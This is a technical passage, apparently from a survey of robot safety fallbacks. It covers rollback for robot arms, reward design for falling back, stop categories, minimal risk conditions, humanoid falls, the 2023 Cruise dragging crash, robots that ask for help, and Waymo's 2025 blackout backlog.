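*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar retreat to robot arms, and its tests show why the robot's position matters as much as its next plan. It is designed for vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SafeLoop leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate program to estimate how likely a hazard is in the next few moments and how soon it would occur. About once a second, a small controller decides whether to carry on, save the arm's current position as a waypoint, or move back to a saved one. After the arm moves back, the network generates a new plan. Because these networks generate plans partly at random, the new plan may differ from the one that was leading towards a hazard.

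The hazards include collisions, uncontrolled arm motion, dropped objects, and objects knocked over on the way. SafeLoop would therefore count some accidents that FIPER's stacking test ignored.

Lou and colleagues ran 24 simulated tasks 16 times each. With one of the networks, π0, they compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard to the robot's body | Runs with a hazard to objects |
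|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New plan from the current position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Rollback, then a new plan (SafeLoop) | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Replanning from the same spot helped less because an arm already wedged against something may have no good next move. Halting whenever the program predicted a hazard reduced the success rate almost to zero. On three physical tasks, with 25 runs each, SafeLoop cut hazards by about 78% and completed about as many tasks as the network alone.

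Rollback restores the arm's position but not the rest of the scene, so a cup the arm has broken stays broken. The saved waypoints are also not proven safe, since they are only positions where the predicted risk was below a threshold. If the network's error is systematic rather than random, the network may produce the same bad plan again from the waypoint.

### Fallbacks composed for the occasion

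The fallbacks described so far come from a list written in advance, which may not cover a situation that nobody foresaw. Some researchers have proposed using large language models, or models that also take in images, to choose or assemble a response on the spot.

*Real-time anomaly detection and reactive planning with large language models* (Sinha et al., 2024) introduced AESOP, which splits the work between a fast monitor and a slow language model. When the monitor raises an alarm, the language model assesses whether the anomaly matters and which fallback suits it, such as which of several sites a drone should land on. While the model runs, the drone makes only movements that keep all the candidate fallbacks within reach. FORTRESS, a later system, does more of the slow reasoning beforehand. It uses a model to propose places to retreat to and kinds of danger to avoid, so that a faster planner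 can find a route once the alarm comes.

The rule for allowing actions changes when the robot has to wait for an answer. A robot that can choose its backup instantly needs only one of its backups to remain available. A robot waiting for a language model doesn't yet know which fallback it will receive, so if R₁ to Rₙ are the sets of states from which each candidate works, it has to stay in all of them at once:

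f(x, u) ∈ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Adding candidates to the list gives the model more options but shrinks this set, which leaves the robot less room to move while it waits.

Delay also lengthens the stopping distance. A robot that moves at speed v for T seconds before braking at deceleration a covers vT + v²/2a. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the learned model typically took 590 milliseconds to reach a decision on the robot's own computer, and the hard safety check took 14. At 1.5 m/s, the hospital robot would travel 0.89 m while waiting for the model and 2 cm while waiting for the check. The designers therefore never let the robot's control loop wait for the learned model.

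Wang and colleagues object that methods based on language models are inefficient and give little insight into how the particular policy tends to fail. Even if a planner can prove that the drone can reach each landing site, the proof doesn't cover the model's judgement about which site is empty of people.

### The price of a fallback

A robot that can always fall back could avoid nearly every error by never attempting its task. Designers who train a robot with rewards therefore have to decide how much a fallback is worth. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a fallback, where c is between 0 and 1.

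If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. Falling back gives a guaranteed reward of c, so trying is better only if p > c.

The choice of c implies a judgement about harm. Compared with the fallback, a success gains 1 − c and an error loses c, so an error is c/(1 − c) times as bad as a success is good. This ratio rises from two-thirds at c = 0.4 to nine at c = 0.9. All errors also receive the same reward of 0, whether the robot drops a towel or injures somebody.

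A system that gets no reward for falling back has reason to take any chance of success. Arora and colleagues saw this in a language model they trained to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. Trained without a reward for falling back, the model made far more errors late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish safely and could only get a reward by gambling.

### How training can collapse in SafeMaze

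The rule p > c is simple, but standard training methods may fail to learn it. Arora and colleagues built a test called SafeMaze, in which a small neural network steers an agent through a 15 × 15 grid. Reaching the goal within 50 steps is a success, and hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. A passage that is always clear leads to a "safe" square, which counts as the fallback. The agent can always reach the goal in time, so a perfect navigator would never need the safe square.

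They used two common training methods, GRPO and RLOO, which make the network more likely to repeat attempts that earned more reward than its others. With c = 0.4, both methods soon produced an agent that went to the safe square every time. RLOO gave the same result at every value of c they tested from 0.3 upwards. With c = 0.1, the agent almost stopped using the safe square and kept attempting the goal despite a high error rate. With c = 0.2, it retained some success but soon stopped improving.

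The network's initial success rate of close to 20% explains the pattern. At c = 0.4, falling back gave about twice the reward of an average attempt, so training pushed the agent towards the safe square before it had learned to solve mazes. At c = 0.1, attempts gave more reward on average, so training pushed the agent towards attempting the maze. In both cases the agent adopted one response for all mazes instead of distinguishing hard ones from easy ones.

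Once the agent nearly always falls back, it has trouble learning anything else. Suppose that it falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and makes an error 1% of the time, with c = 0.4. Its average reward J is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.402. In the simplest such policy, which has one adjustable score for each outcome, the training signal that raises the score for success is

p_S(1 − J) = 0.01 × 0.598 ≈ 0.006,

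where p_S is the probability of success. As successes become rarer, the signal that could bring them back fades in proportion. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Adding a bonus for random exploration, a standard remedy, did not prevent the collapse in their tests.

Their own remedy, GracefulRL, keeps the same ranking of outcomes but trains the agent to maximise a different quantity:

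(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_E is the probability of an error. The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, so the agent always has a strong incentive to recover some successes. In the example above, the signal towards success becomes about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as strong.

The new objective doesn't quite reproduce the original rule. If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, and p is at least c, the objective is highest when the agent always tries, which matches the original rule. If p is below c, the original reward would favour never trying, but the new objective is highest when the agent tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c = 0.4 and p = 0.1, the agent would attempt the task two-thirds of the time. In practice, training uses batches of attempts, and if none in a batch succeeds, the first term drops out and the update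 only discourages errors. The mismatch therefore matters most for tasks where success is unlikely but still realistically possible, and in a physical robot some of the extra attempts could hurt people.

In SafeMaze, GracefulRL had higher success rates and lower error rates than the methods Arora and colleagues compared it with. It collapsed at c = 0.8 when each update used 16 or 32 attempts, but retained some success with 64. In Minesweeper with c = 0.5, it won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, while the model trained without a reward for falling back won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. RLOO collapsed in Minesweeper too. On a set of competition mathematics problems, telling the trained model to be careful instead of optimistic cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the rate of correct answers by 3.1 percentage points.

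None of these tests used a physical robot, and in all of them the fallback was certain to work. The passage to the safe square never closes, and a model can't fail at declining to answer a mathematics problem. If a robot's fallback works only with probability s and otherwise causes an error, its value falls from c to sc, and attempting the task is better whenever the chance of success p is greater than sc. For c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 80% to 40%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that an appropriate fallback can be hard to specify and may differ substantially between fields.

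## Stopping as the default

Stopping is the most common fallback, and designers of physical robots often treat it as always available and free of danger, like the safe square in SafeMaze. A robot can stop without identifying what has gone wrong, so it can respond to any alarm in the same way. Braking is also easier to test than a manoeuvre that depends on the surroundings, and a stationary robot gives people time to work out what is happening.

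Stopping removes the kinetic energy, ½mv², that a moving robot would bring to a collision. A 450 kg hospital cart travelling at 1.5 m/s has about 506 joules, roughly what a 50 kg weight gains by falling one metre. This calculation covers only the robot's own motion, not whether the robot can stay upright without power or has stopped somewhere dangerous.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

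- Category 0: the machine cuts power to its motors at once. Its moving parts coast or fall until friction or a mechanical brake stops them.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under control and cuts the power once it is at rest.
- Category 2: the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on, so its motors can hold a position.

With its brakes working, the hospital robot stops from 1.5 m/s in 0.75 m. If it had no mechanical brake and cut its power at once, only friction would slow it, at 0.3 m/s² (another invented figure), and it would roll v²/2a = 3.75 m, five times as far. For this reason, many machines have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open and that clamp shut when the power goes off.

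Cutting the power protects people from a fault in the control software that could start the motors again. IEC 60204-1 therefore requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1. But the machine then can't move out of anyone's way. A nurse might clear the doorway for Person X by sending one command to a cart that still has power, but may have to restart or drag a cart that has clamped its brakes and shut down.

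### The minimal risk condition

The stop categories describe what the machine does with its power, while J3016's minimal risk condition describes the stable, stopped state that an automated car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it has to abandon a trip. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. He adds that safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

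A car with level 3 automation drives itself, but a person has to take over when the system cannot continue. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the kind of failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances at the time. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the definition therefore sets no minimum standard. If the condition is whatever state a particular system can reach, a system that can only stop in its current lane always meets it. That system would then count as level 4, even though a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of level 3.

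Smith proposes splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its automated driving system. The "expected" condition ignores the limits of the driving system and allows only for those of the rest of the vehicle and the road. His minimum standard is that the car should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the road prevents it. He gives three examples:

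| What ends the trip | Where the car can stop | Where Smith expects it to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In its lane | In its lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | In its lane | In its lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys sensors, so the system can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear | In its lane | On the shoulder |

After the collision with the deer, stopping in the lane may still be the car's best option, and Smith does not want it to swerve blindly towards the shoulder. But he wants the stop to count as a failure of the driving system, because otherwise a maker that left out backup sensors or backup power would face a lower standard than one that included them.

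Smith acknowledges that his proposal needs a boundary between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to draw. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a car designed from the start to drive itself. Stolte and colleagues' steering example has the same difficulty. But J3016 already draws such a boundary elsewhere, so Smith's proposal doesn't introduce the problem.

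Smith returned to the argument in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after Waymo's cars stopped in intersections during a San Francisco power cut. He writes that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In the same post, Smith regretted that "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition". Drafters of the new United Nations rules have made that change. SAE, which publishes J3016, uses the new term in *ADS* (2026), a paper it submitted to the UN working group in April. A proposed amendment from May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the regulation's tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

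The regulation is not yet in force. When the UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they were expected to take effect in about a month. But a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. The April 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), kept the term.

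"Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal", since nobody has to show that the risk is minimal. But the new name doesn't add Smith's minimum standard. Under proposed guidance to the rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should stop fully and have its parking brake on. The examples of acceptable end states range from the nearest parking spot to stopping in the lane. SAE's paper also notes that the rules don't define an unsafe place to stop or require a manufacturer to report that a car reached its mitigated risk condition in one. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could therefore count as having succeeded.

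### Robots that fall over when they stop

Unlike a cart or a car, a two-legged robot falls if its motors lose power, because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. Only a category 2 stop, which keeps the motors powered, leaves it standing, but IEC 60204-1 doesn't accept that category as an emergency stop.

A working group at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has been writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots "with actively controlled stability", which includes legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. It was still a draft in 2025, so manufacturers had no finished standard for how a humanoid should stop in an emergency.

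Other researchers accept that the robot will sometimes fall and try to make the fall less damaging. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. When it detects that a fall has become unavoidable, it hands control to a second network trained to fall in a way that protects the hardware. In the main setting, the first network detects the fall about 0.41 seconds before the robot hits the ground.

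They compared SafeFall with three other responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. One was damping mode, in which the joints stop holding a pose and only resist movement, rather like a door closer. The values are averages of the highest force in each fall:

| Response once a fall is unavoidable | Peak force inside a joint | Peak force from contact | Contact with the head, hands or other protected parts |
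|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,096 N | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,064 N | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Damping mode | 2,844 N | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,361 N | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

When SafeFall's falling controller was paired with a walking controller it had not trained with, the peak joint force was 2,444 N, compared with 4,780 N in damping mode. The improvement was smaller on a physical robot, where SafeFall reduced the peak impulse, measured over a tenth of a second, from 367 to 286 newton-seconds, or 22%.

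These figures measure damage only to the robot. In training, a force on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as the same force on a shin, and 2,000 times as much as one on the torso. Meng and colleagues based these weights on each part's price and importance. The formula has no term for a person standing nearby, even though the robot learned to throw out its arms and twist its waist by 180 degrees as it fell. Full-size humanoids weigh between 30 and 80 kg, so a fall that protects the cameras could still injure someone. SafeFall also works reliably only on nearly flat ground, but a falling robot could do some of the worst damage on stairs.

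A false alarm is also harmful, because it would probably make a steady robot drop to the floor. The predictor wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable moments. It runs 50 times a second, so if errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. The rate in calm walking is presumably much lower, since the researchers collected their data by disturbing robots until they fell, and errors tend to cluster. They saw no false alarms when they pushed the physical robot gently.

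A legged robot that has lost only its sight may be able to avoid falling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, taught a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk by feel when its depth camera became unreliable. They first trained a controller in simulation with a map of the ground, randomly hiding the map so that the controller also learned to walk without it. They then trained a second controller to imitate the first using camera images. A gate blocks the visual information when a learned reliability score drops below 0.5 and lets it through again only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the gate from switching rapidly back and forth.

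With badly corrupted images, PROOF crossed the simulated terrain in 95 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on whether the ground was rough, sloping or stepped. A version without the gate succeeded in 73 to 96. A version that had never practised without the map failed every time, so the practice mattered far more than the gate. On the physical robot, the researchers covered the camera, dazzled it with a flashlight and waved a mirror in front of it. The robot failed only under strong motion blur on stairs, succeeding in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s.

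Walking by feel has its own assumption about harm, that the robot can discover whatever lies ahead by touching it. The researchers left gaps and narrow beams out of the corrupted-image tests because the robot can't prepare for an edge it can't see. It would also notice a person on the floor only on contact. PROOF is therefore most useful as a way to stay upright. The researchers also tested it at a commanded speed of zero, where the robot only has to keep its balance, which is what stopping means for a legged robot.

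### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A car can stop without losing its balance, but where it stops matters. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made a bad stop much worse by trying to reach a better place to stop.

Cruise commissioned a report on the crash from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for it. Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from that report, but parts of its technical analysis are blacked out. He recommends assuming that the report puts Cruise in the best possible light.

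At 9:29 pm, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane next to the kerb, with a human-driven Nissan beside it. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman then stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
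| −7.9 | The woman enters the crossing. The software soon predicts that she will be clear of the car's lane in time | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane, then stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses track of her, apart from intermittent detections | 17.6 mph |
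| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her. The software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
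| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement | Pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The second movement dragged her about 20 feet. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but wheel slip interrupted it. The software never identified a person as the cause of the slip. She survived with severe injuries.

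According to Exponent, the car would have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. It took about half a second to send the braking command and covered roughly 14 of the 21.5 feet in that time.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's view that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, using Exponent's own data. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it could not act on this because it did not account for collisions between other road users. Koopman also objects that the Cruise car gained 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crossing.

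A stop also includes what happens while the car is stationary. In Smith's examples, the car calls for help. In this case, a bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them.

Cruise then told federal regulators about the collision in two reports that left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Koopman thinks the department was reacting more to the missing information than to the crash.

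### The perception error and the pull-over rule

The dragging happened only because the car's software misread the scene and a rule made that mistake dangerous. Exponent found no broken components or program crashes. The car did what Cruise had designed it to do in the situation its software had wrongly inferred.

The software had lost track of the woman, and its sensors had a poor view of the area right in front of the car, so it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. It also misjudged the car's position and didn't register that the car was already in the kerb lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified them as part of a person.

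Cruise's rule was that its robotaxis should pull over after a side impact without waiting for anyone's approval. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen this rule because the public and local officials had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. The report gives no reason beyond the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition.

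The car would have stayed where it was, and the dragging would not have happened, if the software had recognised a frontal impact or if the rule had been to stay put after any collision that might involve a person, however the software classified it. Changing the rule also protects against perception errors that nobody has discovered yet. This matters because perception is at its worst after a crash. A person may be too close for the sensors to detect, the sensors may be damaged, and the training data probably include few examples of legs sticking out from under a car.

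The rule was also inconsistent with the car's behaviour two seconds earlier. The software braked because something was in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to treat such an object as a possible person. They did not apply that assumption after the car had hit the object, when it was most needed.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In its filing of 7 November 2023, quoted in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), it described the defect as a collision detection system that could make the car pull over when it should remain stationary. Cruise said the car would have stayed still on 2 October with the new software. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

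The crash also shows a limit of Smith's minimum standard. He normally expects a car to leave the traffic lane, so pulling over after a minor scrape would meet the standard. With a person under the car, the surroundings rule out pulling over, so he would presumably expect it to stay in the lane. But the car can apply that exception only if its software detects the person. The standard works well for judging a stop afterwards, but it doesn't settle what a car should do when it can't tell whether moving is safe.

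### Waiting for confirmation before moving

Koopman says the car should stay still after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the car. Because present systems can't reliably determine these positions, he proposes that a car should not move after an injury crash without a human driver's input or a very fast response from a remote operator.

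The timeline suggests that the wait for guidance could have been short. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. They saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over. It had requested guidance but set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone could respond.

The connection also worked well enough for remote staff to keep the car still later. Emergency crews arrived within eight minutes and used the car's voice link to ask the staff to keep it in place while they freed her, even though one of its rear tyres was resting on her legs.

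A remote person might not always make the right call. The first video clip showed only three seconds of the collision, and Cruise initially rated the crash as minor because its remote centre had described it that way. A car may also have no connection, or have to wait for an operator. While it is stationary, it can cause a second collision, which is a much greater danger on a freeway than on a street with a 25 mph limit. Koopman accepts that clearing the lane quickly is desirable, but thinks the uncertainty after a crash justifies a brief wait.

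That argument is strong when waiting mostly just delays other people. In the hospital doorway, Person X could be injured if the robot waits. But a robot with only a forward-facing camera cannot rule out that someone is behind it, just as the Cruise car could not rule out that someone was underneath.

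## Waiting for a person to decide

Koopman's proposal for crashes relies on remote assistance, in which a person at a distance answers the robot's questions or suggests what it should do. Designers don't have to write down every judgement about harm in advance, because a person can make some of them on the spot. But each question takes up somebody's time, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask. It also needs something safe to do until the answer arrives.

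### Asking when more than one action is plausible

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a rule called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal. The robot then takes four steps:

1. A large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
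2. The model answers this multiple-choice question, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it shows them to a person, who picks one or stops the robot.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method FIPER uses to limit false alarms. Ren and colleagues collected 400 scenarios with known right answers and recorded the probability the model gave each one. For a tolerated error rate of 15%, the basic method sets the threshold at the 60th lowest of these probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. Both exceed it, so the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl" and the model had given it 0.93, the robot would have gone ahead.

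The right option then remains after step 3 at least 85% of the time, as long as new scenarios come from the same source as the 400. The same bound applies to the robot's success rate only if the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model assigns to a right answer at any step, so the bound covers the whole task.

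On a physical kitchen robot, KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. It completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In a test without the physical robot, an older language model, GPT-3.5, also reached 87% correct plans, but needed help in 86% of cases. The guarantee holds even for a poor model because the threshold falls until enough right answers pass it. This usually lets more wrong answers through too, so people have to answer more questions.

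Like the reward scheme of Arora and colleagues, KnowNo treats all errors as equally bad, even one that starts a fire in the microwave. Option E can still help in a situation unlike any of the 400, but only if the model identifies its list as incomplete.

Later researchers have worked on what to ask and how often. *AmbiK* (2025) is a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing when a robot should ask for clarification. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) adds learning as a third choice. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer. In some of the methods that *PACT* (2026) tests, the language model receives its daily question budget and the number of questions it has already used.

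Without a calibrated threshold, how often a system asks for clarification can depend heavily on the model. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), language models followed a partner's written instructions to place pieces. When they received the pieces as text, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, the newer GPT-5.5 in 8.8% and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

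A 15% error rate may be acceptable if somebody can correct the errors afterwards. Some theorists have studied what an agent can learn when a single mistake may be permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't safely find out which is which by trying one, because a wrong choice is permanent. It needs prior knowledge or someone to ask, whom these theorists call a mentor.

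*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then rates each plan by the lowest value that any of those models predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest rating. The agent lets a mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every plan is rated zero.

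Their main safety result covers events that have never happened before. For any such event E, one possible model matches the real world exactly until E occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out before E occurs. If β is high enough to keep the model in the agent's set, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. In the hospital doorway, staying and reversing could each cause an injury that the robot has never caused before, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would call the nurse.

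The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true model of the world, and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If c · w is 0.001, a β of 95% gives a bound of 50, which is useless for a probability. To bring the bound down to 1%, β has to be 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events just as it avoids bad ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover a kind of accident that has already happened once.

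### How few questions are enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the many models of the world with a measure of similarity. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so a low average risk is not enough. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

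They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and let π(s) be the mentor's choice there. For some constant L,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

In other words, using the mentor's advice for s′ in situation s costs little if the two are close together.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one gives no information about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets advice about most regions, so it has to guess, and the small risks added by each wrong guess compound.

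The result is much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for standard methods to learn. The agent then follows a learned policy, but asks the mentor before acting unless it has a record of the mentor choosing the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and the total gap in safety between agent and mentor approach zero.

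The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this comes to about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n = 1, and about 534,000 if n = 10. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between situations, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. FIPER's missed failures and false alarms show how far working monitors are from that.

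### A mentor who always answers

These proofs bound how often the agent asks, but they do not account for the time it spends waiting. In the 2025 model, the agent sees the situation, asks, receives the mentor's choice and acts within one step, so nothing in the world changes between the question and the answer.

If the mentor doesn't answer, the agent is back in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It has to do something, and standing still is also an action whose consequences it may not know. Plaut and colleagues list the case where a mentor is unavailable as a subject for future work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

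In the doorway case, waiting is itself risky. If Person X's 10% chance of injury builds up evenly over five minutes, which is an extra assumption, each minute the nurse takes to answer adds two percentage points to X's risk. That increase equals the risk to Person Y from reversing, although Y's injury would be worse. Calling the nurse is a good fallback if she answers within seconds. If she takes several minutes, the robot has in effect chosen to stay without anyone deciding that it should.

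### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed answers, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

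The early hours went fairly smoothly. According to the Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing in March 2026, requests built up into the evening until cars stood still at junctions. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and the power company's estimates of when electricity would return proved too optimistic. Waymo eventually suspended service and told its cars to pull over and park.

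Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but a Waymo spokesperson said that just over 800 entered the outage zone between noon and 11 pm. SFCTA's figure therefore counts stoppages, and some cars stopped more than once.

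People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo as well. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one official spent 53 minutes on hold. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said her responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

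Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the assistants recommended, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the last explanation best, although a backlog could result from either poor sorting or too few assistants. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In such a jam, answering questions in the order they arrive may achieve little, because a car at the back can't use its answer until the car in front has moved.

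### How a short queue becomes a long one

This can happen quickly, for example in a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars with 20 remote helpers, where each answer takes one minute. A car stops when it asks for help and drives on when it gets an answer.

On an ordinary day, each car sends one question for every two hours of driving. The fleet therefore sends about 6.7 questions a minute (800/120), which keeps about 7 helpers busy and leaves 13 free.

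Then the power fails, and each car requests help once every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept driving, they would send 80 requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only 20. The queue grows until only 200 cars are still driving, which together send 20 requests a minute. The other 600 are waiting, including 20 whose requests the helpers are working on. Since 20 cars get an answer each minute, a car waits 600/20 = 30 minutes.

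Once every helper is busy, the number of stopped cars is approximately

N − hτ/s,

where N is the number of cars, h the number of helpers, τ the driving time between requests and s the time per answer.

| Driving time between requests | Cars driving | Cars stopped | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 793 | 7 | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 787 | 13 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
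| 20 minutes | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
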